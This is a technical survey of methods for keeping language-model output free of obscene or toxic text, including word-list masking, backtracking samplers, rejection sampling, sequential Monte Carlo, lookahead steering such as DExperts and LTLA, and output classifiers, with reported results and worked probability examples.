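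One difficulty is the size of the table, which would have eight billion entries for 80,000 states and 100,000 tokens. Koo and colleagues note that a state is slow to process when it permits nearly every token, and a list of forbidden words permits nearly every token in every state. They prepare masks in advance for such states. For a word list, the operator could store only the few blocked tokens for each state.

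Koo and colleagues' system takes milliseconds or less to prepare and a few microseconds per token to run. An earlier tool, Outlines, needed tens of seconds to prepare its more complex constraints. They tested the system on output formats, where it raised a small Gemma model's share of correctly formatted answers from 9% to 100%. They did not test it on forbidden words, but the same construction applies to them.

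### Backtracking with Antislop

Paech and colleagues wrote the Antislop sampler to remove phrases that language models overuse, such as "voice barely above a whisper". It scans the text after every token and intervenes only when a complete listed phrase appears. It then goes back to the phrase's first token, multiplies that token's probability by 10^(−10s), where s is a strength between 0 and 1, and draws again. This divides the probability by 100 at s = 0.2 and by 10 billion at s = 1.

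The sampler acts only after the whole phrase appears, so "cat" stays available until the model has written "catatonic". Even then, the sampler penalizes "cat" only at that position. The list can also contain regular expressions, so it can cover sentence patterns as well as fixed phrases.

At low strength, the sampler sometimes lets a listed phrase through. Paech and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for an essay on tapestry weaving when "tapestry" is on the list and the strength, s, is 0.2. After "The art of", the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the runner-up, "Mural", 0.0005. The penalty cuts "Tapestry" to 0.0099, which is still about twenty times as likely as "Mural". To avoid incoherent choices, the sampler also discards any token less than a tenth as likely as the top one, so "Mural" is removed and "Tapestry" is chosen again. The sampler then ignores the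 match at that position, since it would otherwise loop forever.

This leniency makes sense for clichés. At s = 0.4, the sampler removed about 90% of listed phrases from ordinary stories but allowed them when the prompt called for them. For obscenity it is a weakness, because a word gets through when the model is most likely to use it. The operator of a children's app would want s = 1, at which even "Mural" would have been much more likely than "Tapestry".

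In tests on 1,000 story prompts with a Gemma model, Antislop removed every phrase on lists of up to 8,000 entries. GPT-5 rated the writing slightly higher than the unfiltered model's, which scored 68 out of 100. Banning the first token of each phrase instead lowered the score to 28 with 8,000 entries, and the text became repetitive, misspelled and incoherent.

Antislop slowed generation by 69% when blocking 1,000 phrases and by 96% when blocking 8,000, so a story took about three times as long with the shorter list and 25 times as long with the longer one. Much of the slowdown came from the choice of phrases. The list held those the model was most prone to writing, so the sampler might backtrack hundreds of times in one text. A list of obscenities would trigger far less often in ordinary use and should slow generation much less, but Paech and colleagues did not test this and leave toxic text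 to future work.

A backtracking filter also needs to hold back any text that could still turn into a listed phrase.

An earlier system, *IterGen* (Ugare, Gumaste and colleagues, 2024), backtracks by units such as a word or a sentence. Ugare and colleagues used it to stop models from revealing email addresses from their training data. Each of the nine models tested leaked between 45 and 67 addresses without IterGen and none with it, though each response took 0.12 to 0.21 seconds longer. The method suits email addresses, slurs and specified names because a program can recognise them exactly. IterGen lowers the probability of tokens it has already tried so that the model doesn't repeat a deleted choice, and Ugare and colleagues acknowledge that this can skew what the model writes.

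### How masking distorts the text

Any method that repairs a text one step at a time unavoidably introduces some skew. Suppose a text is equally likely to begin with token A or token B. After A, the next token is a listed word 90% of the time, and after B it never is. Out of 1,000 unfiltered texts, 500 begin with A, but only 50 of those are clean. All 500 that begin with B are clean, so A begins 50 of the 550 clean texts, or 9%. A method that blocks the listed word only after A has been chosen still begins about half of its texts with A.

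If the operator masks the oath, A still begins 50% of the texts, because the mask acts only at the second token, after the model has already selected the quarrel. Every text is now clean, but the mixture is quite different from the mixture of clean texts the model writes without the mask.

In general, let Zₜ be the total probability of the permitted tokens at step t. This is 1 minus the hazard, counting only listed words as offences. Masking divides by Zₜ at every step, so a clean text of n tokens gets the probability

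P_masked(text) = P(text) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

Conditioning on cleanliness keeps the model's clean texts in their original proportions, because it divides the probability of each one by the same number, the overall chance Z that a text is clean. Masking instead divides each text's probability by the product of the chances, at each step, that the next word is allowed. This product is smallest for texts where the model was most likely to use a listed word. In the example, it is 0.1 for the quarrel and 1 for the picnic, so masking makes the quarrel ten times more likely, relative to the picnic, than conditioning does.

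The distortion can grow with length. If a quarrelsome story has a hazard of 1 in 1,000 at every token and a peaceful one has none, masking overweights the quarrelsome story relative to the peaceful one by a factor of 2.7 over 1,000 tokens and 149 over 5,000. If all stories carry the same hazard, the product is the same for each, so there is no distortion.

Masking listed words can remove the swearing from a quarrel but leave the quarrel itself. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the operator wants, and a user who asked for a quarrel may be happy with it. But masking also keeps the model in passages where unlisted abuse is likely. This may partly explain why blocking listed words did so little to reduce GPT-2's toxicity, though the experiment didn't test that explanation.

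Masking can also lead to dead ends, where every permitted continuation is bad. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun et al., 2025) illustrates this with a rule that no word may exceed five letters. A model can follow the rule as far as "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" and then have no sensible way to continue. Banning specific words causes milder versions of this problem. After "The sailor didn't give a", most of the probability may be on swear words, and masking them leaves the model to choose among unlikely words.

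A whole-word rule can force the model to add letters to a listed word that it would not otherwise have written. The rule has to allow "darn", since the word might become "darnel", but then forbids the space that would end it. Backtracking avoids this by returning to the start of the word.

### Rejection sampling and its cost

Rejection sampling, which means regenerating the text until it passes the check, removes the distortion. The system uses no mask, so accepted texts occur in exactly the same proportions as among the model's own clean texts. In the example, 9% of them begin with A.

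The expected number of attempts is 1/Z, where Z is again the chance that a text is clean. With a constant hazard h and n tokens, that is 1/(1 − h)ⁿ:

| Tokens | Attempts at a hazard of 1 in 1,000 | Attempts at a hazard of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 1.01 |
| 5,000 | 149 | 1.05 |
| 10,000 | about 22,000 | 1.1 |

These figures, 2.7 and 149, are the same as those for the distortion. Masking produces a clean text in one attempt but introduces that distortion.

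The system can save work by abandoning each attempt as soon as a listed word appears. At the higher hazard, it then generates about 148,000 tokens on average to get one clean text of 5,000 tokens, instead of about 744,000. That is still roughly 30 tokens for each one the reader sees. At the lower hazard, rejection sampling takes little computation even for a long story, so an operator has little reason to use anything more complicated.

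In some tasks, rejection sampling needs fewer attempts if it keeps a record of its failures. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) stores every beginning that has proved invalid and rules it out in later attempts. The accepted texts keep exactly the relative probabilities the model gave them. When a model wrote formulas for molecules, this method needed 183 attempts to produce 100 valid ones, compared with 793 for ordinary rejection sampling.

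Remembering failed attempts would probably do little to prevent offensive words in prose. Parys and colleagues report that the method struggles when violations are individually unlikely and don't share a beginning. A swear word on page three is such a violation. The next attempt will almost certainly diverge from the earlier one long before page three, so remembering that text doesn't help.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

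Sequential Monte Carlo reduces the distortion without waiting for whole texts to fail. It writes several drafts at once and shifts effort towards those that have run into the least trouble. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, describe a cycle of three steps:

1. Extend each draft by one token, with forbidden tokens masked.
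2. Multiply the draft's weight by Zₜ, the share of probability that the mask left.
3. Draw a new set of drafts from the old ones in proportion to their weights, so that heavy drafts are copied and light ones tend to disappear.

In the example with A and B, about 50 of 100 drafts begin with A and 50 with B. At the second token, the mask removes 90% of the probability after A and none after B, so each A draft has a weight of 0.1 and each B draft a weight of 1. The A drafts then have a total weight of 5 and the B drafts 50, so a new set of 100 drafts will contain about nine that begin with A, which is the right proportion.

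The correction is only approximate when there are few drafts. With two, both begin with A one time in four, and reweighting then cannot recover B. More drafts require more computation, although graphics processors can extend many of them in parallel. In a long text, repeated copying may leave only drafts that share the same early pages, so the method can no longer correct a choice made there.

Loula and colleagues tested it with ten drafts on program code, database queries, planning goals and molecules, but not on offensive language. For database queries, masking alone gave correct results 55.9% of the time. Adding the weights raised this to 59.7%, and the full method, which also checked column names against the tables, reached 62.0%. Gains were larger on planning goals and molecules, but they came mostly from extra checks rather than the weights. Loula and colleagues suggest that the distortion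 may be milder in these formal tasks than in ordinary prose, which would make the correction more valuable for stories and chat.

Lipkin and colleagues speed up the masking step with a method called adaptive weighted rejection sampling. It draws a token, then checks it. If the token fails, the method removes it and draws again from the rest. This gives each token the same probability as a full mask would, but typically requires checking two or three tokens instead of 100,000. On a pattern-matching task, the method took 0.13 seconds per text, about 50 times faster than checking the whole vocabulary, with no loss of accuracy.

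The catch is that sequential Monte Carlo needs Zₜ, and a program that has checked three tokens doesn't know the total. Lipkin and colleagues estimate it by continuing to draw until a second token passes. The estimate is

(1 − ψ) / (n + 1)

where ψ is the combined probability of the tokens rejected before the first success and n is the number rejected in both rounds. Suppose "darn", at 0.01, is the only forbidden token. If no draw hits it, the estimate is 1. If the first draw hits it, the estimate is 0.99/2, or 0.495, and if only the second round does, it is 0.5. Single estimates can be far off, but their average is exactly the true value of 0.99, and that is enough for the weights to work.

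With five drafts, the combined method produced valid files in JSON, a common data format, 90.3% of the time, compared with 78.1% for masking alone and 68.3% for the plain model. It took 10.5 seconds per file, while masking alone took 3.8 and the plain model 2.4. None of the five tasks involved offensive language. For a plain word list, the faster check would matter little, since an automaton already supplies the mask with almost no extra computation. It could matter more if the check were slow, as with a classifier.

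### Looking further ahead

Sequential Monte Carlo still responds to the risk of a listed word only when the word is about to appear. A better method would account for this risk earlier, when the model chooses between A and B. If the system knew the probability that each choice leads to a clean text, 0.1 for A and 1 for B, it could multiply the model's probabilities for A and B by those numbers and get the correct mix of texts with a single draft. For a real model, computing these probabilities exactly would require summing over all possible continuations.

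*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) approximates them in two ways. The simpler version works backwards through an automaton from the last permitted token, marking the states from which the text can still finish correctly in the space left. It then masks any token that leads to an unmarked state. The fuller version adds a hidden Markov model, a much simpler model of text trained to imitate the language model. Together with the automaton, this model estimates how likely the text is to finish correctly, and the system favours tokens that raise that likelihood.

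When the model had to write function calls, both versions met the required format every time, compared with 95% to 99% for masking. The simpler version slowed generation by a factor of 1.1, about the same as masking, and the fuller version by a factor of 3.1 to 10.2, depending on the size of the hidden Markov model. On database queries with eight drafts, the fuller version was right 69.1% of the time and masking 67.2%. With a single draft, the fuller version was right less often than masking (56.2% against 59.8%), so it still depended on the other drafts to correct its errors.

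Dang and colleagues mention toxic content as a use for such constraints but did not test it. Their simpler version would add almost nothing to a ban on words. A function call is useless without its closing bracket, but a clean story is still clean if it stops early, so an ordinary mask already succeeds every time. The fuller version could steer a story away from a quarrel before the characters start swearing, but only to avoid words that an automaton can recognise.

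## Steering generation away from offensive text

The insult "You're as much use as a cold kettle" contains no word an operator would put on a blocklist, so masking can't prevent it. Steering can make it less likely by responding to how the text seems likely to continue. The main steering methods all approximate the same rule, some more loosely than others, and differ in how they estimate the one part that is too large to compute.

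### The rule and why no program can follow it exactly

Suppose a model should write as it normally does, except that the finished text must be acceptable. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new information, then gives the probability of the next token xₜ:

P(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁, acceptable) ∝ P(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) × P(acceptable | x₁…xₜ)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor is the model's ordinary probability for the token. The second is the chance that the text will turn out acceptable if the model chooses that token. The program multiplies the two for every candidate and divides by the total, so that the results sum to one. After "You're as", with three candidates and invented numbers, that gives:

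| Next token | Ordinary probability | Chance of an acceptable text | Product | Steered probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kind | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.475 | 0.61 |
| much | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.120 | 0.15 |
| tall | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.190 | 0.24 |

The rule halves the probability of "much" because the word, though inoffensive in itself, often leads to an insult here. If the model still generates "much", the rule then favours harmless endings such as "much a part of the family as I am". A system that followed the rule exactly would produce each text with the same probability as rejection sampling, but would need only one draft.

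The second factor is the difficulty. It is a sum over every possible continuation:

P(acceptable | x₁…xₜ) = Σ P(continuation | x₁…xₜ) × P(acceptable | x₁…xₜ, continuation)

GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so with 20 tokens left to write there are about 10⁹⁴ continuations, and the program has to sum over them separately for each candidate. It could sample continuations instead, but it would need new samples at every step, and if one continuation in 1,000 is offensive, a hundred samples will usually contain none.

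### Predicting the outcome from a prefix

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, train a classifier to estimate the second factor directly. They take finished texts with known labels and cut each one after its first token, its second and so on. Every prefix gets the label of the whole text. If 40% of the training texts that begin "You're as much" turn out acceptable, a well-trained classifier should give that prefix about 0.4. The program puts this estimate straight into the rule:

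P_FUDGE(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) ∝ P(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) × C(x₁…xₜ)

where C is the classifier's output. To save time, it considers only the 200 most likely tokens at each step.

Yang and Klein tested FUDGE on poetry, topics and formality, not on toxicity. In the poetry test, GPT-2 had to complete a couplet from a Shakespeare sonnet with a line that had the right metre, rhymed and ended a sentence. It never succeeded unaided, but did so 44% of the time with FUDGE. One line ended "That's pretty clear" to rhyme with "fear", with "pretty" adding the syllables needed to put "clear" in the right place. Steering away from an insult requires the same kind of planning. Yang and Klein note that the method can't guarantee success, because the classifier's estimates are imperfect.

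### Comparing a clean model with a toxic one

A classifier like FUDGE's has to read each candidate separately. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, avoid this with a second, smaller language model that can write in two modes, non-toxic and toxic. Let P⁺ and P⁻ be the probabilities it gives a passage in the two modes. If both modes are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

P(non-toxic | x₁…xₜ) = P⁺(x₁…xₜ) / (P⁺(x₁…xₜ) + P⁻(x₁…xₜ))

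Suppose the text so far is equally likely in both modes, and a candidate token has a probability of 0.005 in non-toxic mode and 0.02 in toxic mode. Choosing it would make the text non-toxic with probability 0.005/0.025, or 0.2. One run of the smaller model in each mode gives these numbers for the whole vocabulary. The system then samples from

P_GeDi(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) ∝ P(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) × P(non-toxic | x₁…xₜ)^ω

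where an ω above 1 makes the steering stronger than the exact rule.

In GeDi, Krause and colleagues raise both passage probabilities to the power α/t, where t is the length so far and α is a number set in training. They found that this worked better for texts of varying length, but it also makes each new token count for less as the text grows. By this formula, a candidate's effect on the log odds is 50 times smaller at token 1,000 than at token 20, so the steering should fade over a long story unless ω is increased to compensate.

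Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, use two separate models. They trained an "expert" on about 1.4 million non-toxic online comments and an "anti-expert" on about 160,000 toxic ones. At each step the system adds the weighted difference between their logits, z⁺ and z⁻, to the logits z of the model it is steering:

P_DExperts = softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

This multiplies each token's ordinary probability by (P⁺/P⁻)^α, where P⁺ and P⁻ are now the two models' probabilities for that token, and then rescales. Liu and colleagues set α to 2. With invented logits for the token after "The kettle is", one step looks like this:

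| Token | z | z⁺ | z⁻ | z + 2(z⁺ − z⁻) | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| broken | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| darn | 0.0 | −0.5 | 1.0 | −3.0 | 0.09 | 0.002 |

The probability of "darn" drops from 9% to 0.2%. The probability of "broken" also halves, even though the expert and the anti-expert give it the same logit, because "empty" gains so much.

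DExperts is designed to steer more strongly than the exact rule requires. In the ideal case, P⁺/P⁻ measures how much a token changes the odds that the text is non-toxic. Suppose one token would leave a text 99.9% likely to be non-toxic and another would leave it 99% likely. The exact rule adjusts their probabilities by almost the same factor. But the odds are 999 to 1 and 99 to 1, so DExperts favours the first token by an extra factor of about ten when α is 1 and about a hundred when α is 2.

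DExperts depends on the contrast between its toxic and non-toxic models. When Liu and colleagues generated text with the non-toxic expert alone, the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts was 0.46, not much below the 0.52 of plain GPT-2 Large. Steering GPT-2 Large with both models reduced it to 0.13. The toxic model, or anti-expert, doesn't need much data. With about 650 toxic comments and three minutes of training, DExperts matched GeDi, so an operator could plausibly build an anti-expert for its own definition of offensive text.

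### Using the model's internal state

A language model turns the prefix into a long list of numbers, its hidden state, before computing the logits. PPLM, the slow method that Gehman and colleagues tested on GPT-2, attaches a small classifier to this state. Leaving out some scaling, it then repeats the update

H ← H + s × ∇ log P(acceptable | H)

up to ten times for each token. H is the hidden state, s is the size of the step, and the gradient ∇ is the direction in which a small change raises the classifier's estimate fastest. Further terms keep the text close to what the model would normally write. PPLM is slow because each update means running the network forwards and backwards.

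Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, also read the hidden state but leave it unchanged. Their method, SASA, starts with about two million comments that people have rated for toxicity. It runs them through the model and finds the average state for non-toxic comments, μ₁, and for toxic ones, μ₂. A flat boundary passes midway between these averages, tilted to allow for how the states spread out. The margin of a text with state g is its distance from the boundary, positive on the non-toxic side:

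m = wᵀ(g − b)/‖w‖, with w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂)/2 and b = (μ₁ + μ₂)/2

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records the spread. The system computes a margin for each candidate token and samples from

P_SASA = softmax(z + β × softmax(m))

The inner softmax turns the margins into shares that add up to one. Each share is usually small, which is why Ko and colleagues tried values of β as high as 500. They prove that, at each step, this formula gives the best trade-off between a high share and staying close to the model's ordinary probabilities. This doesn't guarantee that the whole text is the best one available. SASA and PPLM both evaluate only the text so far, except to the extent that the hidden state already contains signs of what is coming.

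### Lookahead with a hidden Markov model

The sum over all continuations becomes manageable if a much simpler model makes the predictions. Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, use a hidden Markov model, which treats a text as a series of hidden states, each producing one token. A state might correspond loosely to "calm" or "quarrelling". Each state depends only on the one before it, and each token only on its state. Weng and colleagues train the hidden Markov model once, on text the language model has generated.

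They also give each token x a weight w(x) between 0 and 1, and estimate the chance that a text is acceptable by multiplying the weights of its tokens. "Kettle" might have a weight of 0.999 and "darn" 0.2. Let Bₜ(z) be the average product of the weights still to come if the text is in state z at token t. At the last token it is 1, because nothing remains. The program then works backwards:

Bₜ(z) = Σ P(z′ | z) × W(z′) × Bₜ₊₁(z′), summed over the next states z′

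where W(z′) is the average weight of the tokens that state z′ produces.

Suppose W is 1 for "calm" and 0.9 for "quarrelling", and the text stays in its current state 90% of the time. With one token left, B is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 for "calm" and 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91 for "quarrelling". With two left, the same calculation gives 0.973 and 0.836. Each extra token adds one round of calculation, so the computation grows linearly with length, not exponentially. The program can compute these values before writing starts and reuse them for every prompt.

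During writing, the system estimates the second factor of the rule as

P(acceptable | x₁…xₜ) ≈ w(x₁) × … × w(xₜ) × Σ P(z | x₁…xₜ) × Bₜ(z)

summed over the states z. The calculation is exact for the hidden Markov model, but only approximate for the language model.

The token weights are a more serious limitation. They are effectively a list rating how bad each word is, so "You're as much use as a cold kettle" gets a good score because each word scores well on its own. The lookahead can steer a story away from a quarrel, but only because quarrels tend to contain words with low weights. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that toxicity depends on more than individual words, and found that neural classifiers matched the toxicity scores better. They argue that exact lookahead with a simple classifier can still work better than approximate lookahead with a good one.

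The hidden Markov model is also poor at using context. It makes almost the same predictions after "they fired the coach after just one" as after "they fired the employee after just one", although "season" is much more likely in the first. Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, address this with LTLA, short for Learning to Look Ahead. A small added layer reads the language model's own hidden state and estimates which state z the simpler model should start from:

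q(continuation | x₁…xₜ) = Σ q(z | x₁…xₜ) × q(continuation | z)

The language model processes the text so far, while the hidden Markov model estimates the text to come. LTLA reduced the simpler model's perplexity by 10% to 15% overall and by 60% for the next token.

Yidou-Weng and colleagues also prove a limit on how much information about the prefix such a model can retain. With 4,096 hidden states, a typical number in their experiments, the lookahead can use at most 12 bits, equivalent to the answers to 12 yes-or-no questions. That may be enough to record that characters are quarrelling, but it is very little for a ten-page story in which "You must be so proud" is a sneer because of something that happened on page two.

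### Results on GPT-2

The appendix to the LTLA paper compares these methods on GPT-2 Large, using RealToxicityPrompts and 25 outputs per prompt. The last column shows the time each method takes relative to the unsteered model. The figure for TRACE comes from Weng and colleagues, and the others come from the LTLA paper.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Relative time |
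|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.385 | 0.254 | 25.6 | 1 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.518 | 32.6 | 40 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.0 | 2 to 3 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.4 | 2 to 3 |
| TRACE | 0.163 | 0.016 | 29.8 | 1.1 |
| LTLA | 0.152 | 0.015 | 29.8 | 1.14 |

It is fairer to compare each method with its own baseline. On that basis, PPLM barely changes the toxicity probability, GeDi cuts it by 58%, DExperts by 75%, and TRACE and LTLA by 94%. PPLM appears to double the probability because its figures, like those for GeDi and DExperts, match the ones Liu and colleagues published in 2021, when the baseline was higher and unsteered GPT-2 Large scored 0.527 and 0.520. PPLM's result is still much worse than the two-thirds reduction that Gehman and colleagues found with ten outputs per prompt, so its performance seems to depend heavily on how researchers set it up.

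The baseline probably differs because the Perspective API changed. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the RealToxicityPrompts dataset in February 2023. The number of prompts scored as toxic had dropped from about 21,700 to 11,700. The toxicity score of "Are you developing an IoT product" had dropped from 0.78 to 0.02. When they rescored the outputs in a public benchmark of 37 models that was about six months old, one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd. They recommend that researchers rescore old outputs instead of copying old scores.

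Even the 75% and 94% are not strictly comparable, because different versions of the classifier produced them. Ko and colleagues list a toxicity probability of 0.021 for DExperts, taken from a later paper, which is close to LTLA's 0.015. LTLA may still be better than DExperts, but these figures aren't enough to show it. Its speed advantage is clearer.

### Speed and longer outputs

Estimates of running time vary widely, especially for PPLM. Liu and colleagues found that PPLM took 25.4 seconds to generate 20 tokens, compared with 0.094 seconds for plain GPT-2 Large, a ratio of 270 rather than 40. Their own method took between two and three and a half times as long as the plain model, depending on the size of the expert and anti-expert. Krause and colleagues measured a ratio of only 1.6 for GeDi, because they were steering a model more than four times the size of the guide. A small guide should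 therefore add relatively little to the running time of a large modern model, provided the two share a vocabulary.

SASA took 2.9 hours on a test that GPT-2 Large finished in 2.1 hours without it. On the larger Llama 2 7B, the test took 3.1 hours with SASA and 2.9 without. LTLA also adds little computation because it reuses a hidden state the language model has already computed.

Steering offsets the growth of risk with length much more than a word list does. If we again assume that all prompts are equally risky, LTLA's figures imply that steering cuts the share of single outputs that are toxic from about 1.2% to 0.06%, a factor of 19. For DExperts, measured against its own baseline, the factor is about five. If the same reductions held at every token, a text steered by LTLA could be about 19 times as long as an unsteered one at the same risk, whereas the word list on GPT-2 allowed only about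 a sixth more length. However, both steering factors come from outputs of about 20 tokens and rely on the Perspective API to classify toxicity.

Yidou-Weng and colleagues also tested LTLA on outputs of 1,000 tokens, with LTLA looking 128 tokens ahead at each step. Expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.369 to 0.156, a second measure fell from 0.226 to 0.006, and perplexity hardly changed. They label the second measure average toxicity, but it is probably the toxicity probability, because their main results for GPT-2 use the same label for toxicity probabilities.

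This result is encouraging, but the unsteered baseline is unexpectedly low. If the risk stays constant at 1.2% per 20 tokens, about 44% of unsteered 1,000-token outputs should contain something toxic, and almost every prompt should produce at least one such output in 25. Yet unsteered GPT-2 scored slightly lower at 1,000 tokens than in the short test. The scores probably describe each output as a whole, so harmless text may have diluted them. The test therefore shows that steering kept the overall tone of long outputs milder, but it provides little evidence of how many contained an offensive sentence.

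### Newer models

Weng and colleagues also tried TRACE on the newer Gemma 2B, where it lowered the toxicity probability from 0.23 to 0.02. Ko and colleagues used prompts selected for reliably provoking toxic text to test SASA on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a 2024 model that Meta had trained to follow instructions. With 25 outputs per prompt, SASA lowered the toxicity probability from 0.89 to 0.17. On the same prompts, it lowered the probability from 0.97 to 0.45 for the older Llama 2 7B, which had no instruction training.

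Ko and colleagues suggest that training a model to behave well also makes toxicity easier to detect in its hidden states. If so, steering might work even better on current models. But both Llama models are small by today's standards, and the prompts were fragments of web text to continue, not requests to a chatbot.

Adding a ban on 403 listed words to SASA lowered Llama 2's expected maximum toxicity on the provocative prompts from 0.43 with SASA alone to 0.18. Even strong steering had therefore left many listed words in the text, so an operator who must exclude particular words still needs a mask. The ban also raised perplexity from 7.2 to 19.7, a sign that the wording had become much less natural.

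### Explicit and implicit hate

Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, repeated the DExperts experiment with GPT-2 Small and one output per prompt. Steering reduced the share of outputs that scored 0.5 or more for toxicity from 4.2% to zero. On prompts from ToxiGen, the dataset of hateful statements that mostly avoid slurs, 1.5% of steered outputs reached that score. They attribute the difference to the anti-expert, which was trained mainly on openly toxic comments.

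That explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. Surana and colleagues didn't run unsteered GPT-2 on the ToxiGen prompts, so DExperts might have removed a larger or smaller share of the toxicity there than in the first test. The figure of 1.5% is also probably too low, since the Perspective API often misses hate expressed in ordinary words.

Steering with DExperts increased the average time per output from 0.2 to 2.0 seconds. Running three models of equal size should take only about three times as long as running one, so much of the delay probably came from the implementation. On ToxiGen the average was 3.2 seconds, which Surana and colleagues attribute to the system working harder on difficult prompts. But DExperts does the same calculation for every token, and these outputs could be 30 tokens long instead of 20, which alone would raise the average from 2.0 to 3.0 seconds.

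### Training and grading with the same classifier

TRACE and LTLA learn their token weights from Perspective API scores, and researchers use the same API to grade the results. This is circular, because any mistake in the classifier affects both stages. If it misses a kind of insult, the steering doesn't learn to avoid it and the grading doesn't penalise it. If it wrongly rates a harmless word as offensive, removing that word improves the steering's grade. DExperts and SASA are less exposed to this problem, since they learn from comments that people labelled. But those comments come from a dataset published by Jigsaw, the Google unit that developed the Perspective API, so the dataset and the API may share some biases.

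Judgments by people and by GPT-4 support the claim that steering helps, but they don't confirm the size of the improvement in the automatic scores. Liu and colleagues showed people pairs of outputs from 120 non-toxic prompts. The judges picked DExperts as less toxic than plain GPT-2 more often than the reverse, but only by about ten percentage points. A modest gap is expected because most single outputs from harmless prompts are harmless even without steering. Weng and colleagues had GPT-4 rate outputs from Gemma 2B for non-toxicity, and the average rating rose from 4.39 to 4.69 with TRACE.

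In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) compared automatic toxicity scores with human ratings more thoroughly. They tested training data filtering, PPLM, and a method that regenerates outputs a classifier rates as toxic. After strong detoxification, human raters often disagreed with the classifier's high toxicity scores.

This is expected, because a classifier's precision drops as toxic text becomes rarer. Pushing the score lower may then mostly remove harmless text, but a researcher who looks only at the score will see continued progress.

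### Text by and about minorities

Steering disproportionately removes harmless text that mentions certain minority groups. Toxic comments mention these groups often, so a model trained on such comments assigns their names a higher probability. If a group's name is three times as likely under the DExperts anti-expert as under the expert, then with α at 2 the system cuts the name's weight to a ninth, even in a sentence about a wedding.

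In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found that several detoxification methods, including PPLM and GeDi, made models worse in general. The harm was greater for African American English than for white-aligned English, and greater for text that mentioned minority groups. Xu and colleagues trace the problem to false associations in the toxicity datasets. Welbl and colleagues found a similar loss for text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects. C4's word list removed text by and about some of the same groups, so replacing a list with a learned model doesn't by itself solve the problem.

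Ko and colleagues tested a steering method called SASA on Llama 2's continuations of sentences about American actors. Without steering, the toxicity probability was 0.066 for women and 0.031 for men. SASA brought the two rates level, but it also reduced nearly all toxicity scores on this dataset to almost zero, which leaves little room for a gap. The steering may have made the model less likely to insult women, but the test didn't measure whether it also made the model worse at writing about them.

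## Classifiers that judge a finished text

A classifier of finished text can assess the whole sentence "You're as much use as a cold kettle", along with the request that led to it, whereas a steering system has to estimate from "You're as much" whether an insult is coming. The classifier can therefore catch insults and hate in ordinary words, which word lists miss, but its mistakes are harder to predict than a list's.

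### From a written policy to a score

Developers start with a written policy that lists the kinds of text to flag. People or language models label thousands of example texts under this policy, and the classifier is trained to match those labels. In most designs the classifier is not given the policy. It learns whatever sets the flagged examples apart, which may be a hateful claim or just the name of a group that hateful texts often mention.

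*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes these steps for a classifier from the AI company Reflection. Its policy has 14 categories, from hate and harassment to chemical weapons. A jury of language models labelled about 60,000 training records, and a larger classifier supplied provisional scores for another 107,000. On a sample of 4,274 responses, the jury agreed with the majority of three human annotators 83% of the time.

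The training texts should also include harmless near-copies of the harmful ones. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), on a family of classifiers from Alibaba, gives the example of pairing "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake". Without such pairs, a classifier might learn to flag the word "make".

The Iris classifier processes a conversation once and gives 14 scores between 0 and 1, one for each category. By default, it flags a response if any score reaches 0.5. The operator decides whether the system then blocks the response, replaces it with a notice, generates another or sends it to a person.

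### Moving the threshold

Suppose a classifier gives an insult a score of 0.72, a lesson explaining why the insult is rude 0.41, and the threat "I know where you live" 0.35. A threshold of 0.5 catches the insult but misses the threat. Lowering it to 0.3 catches both but also flags the lesson. No threshold can catch the threat and pass the lesson, because the classifier scores the lesson higher, so fixing the error requires a better classifier.

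The same trade-off appeared when Ovalle and colleagues tested Iris on 1,040 harmful and 3,298 safe responses. With a threshold that flagged at most 5% of the safe responses, it missed 71 of the harmful ones. With a lower threshold that flagged at most 10%, it missed 26. Lowering the threshold would therefore catch 45 more harmful responses but wrongly flag about 165 more safe ones.

A score of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean a 90% chance that the text is offensive. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, had general-purpose language models classify about 1,400 short English texts, half of them harmful, and found all six of the main models overconfident. A standard correction called temperature scaling converts each score p to log odds, divides by a number T, and converts back:

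log(p′/(1 − p′)) = log(p/(1 − p)) / T

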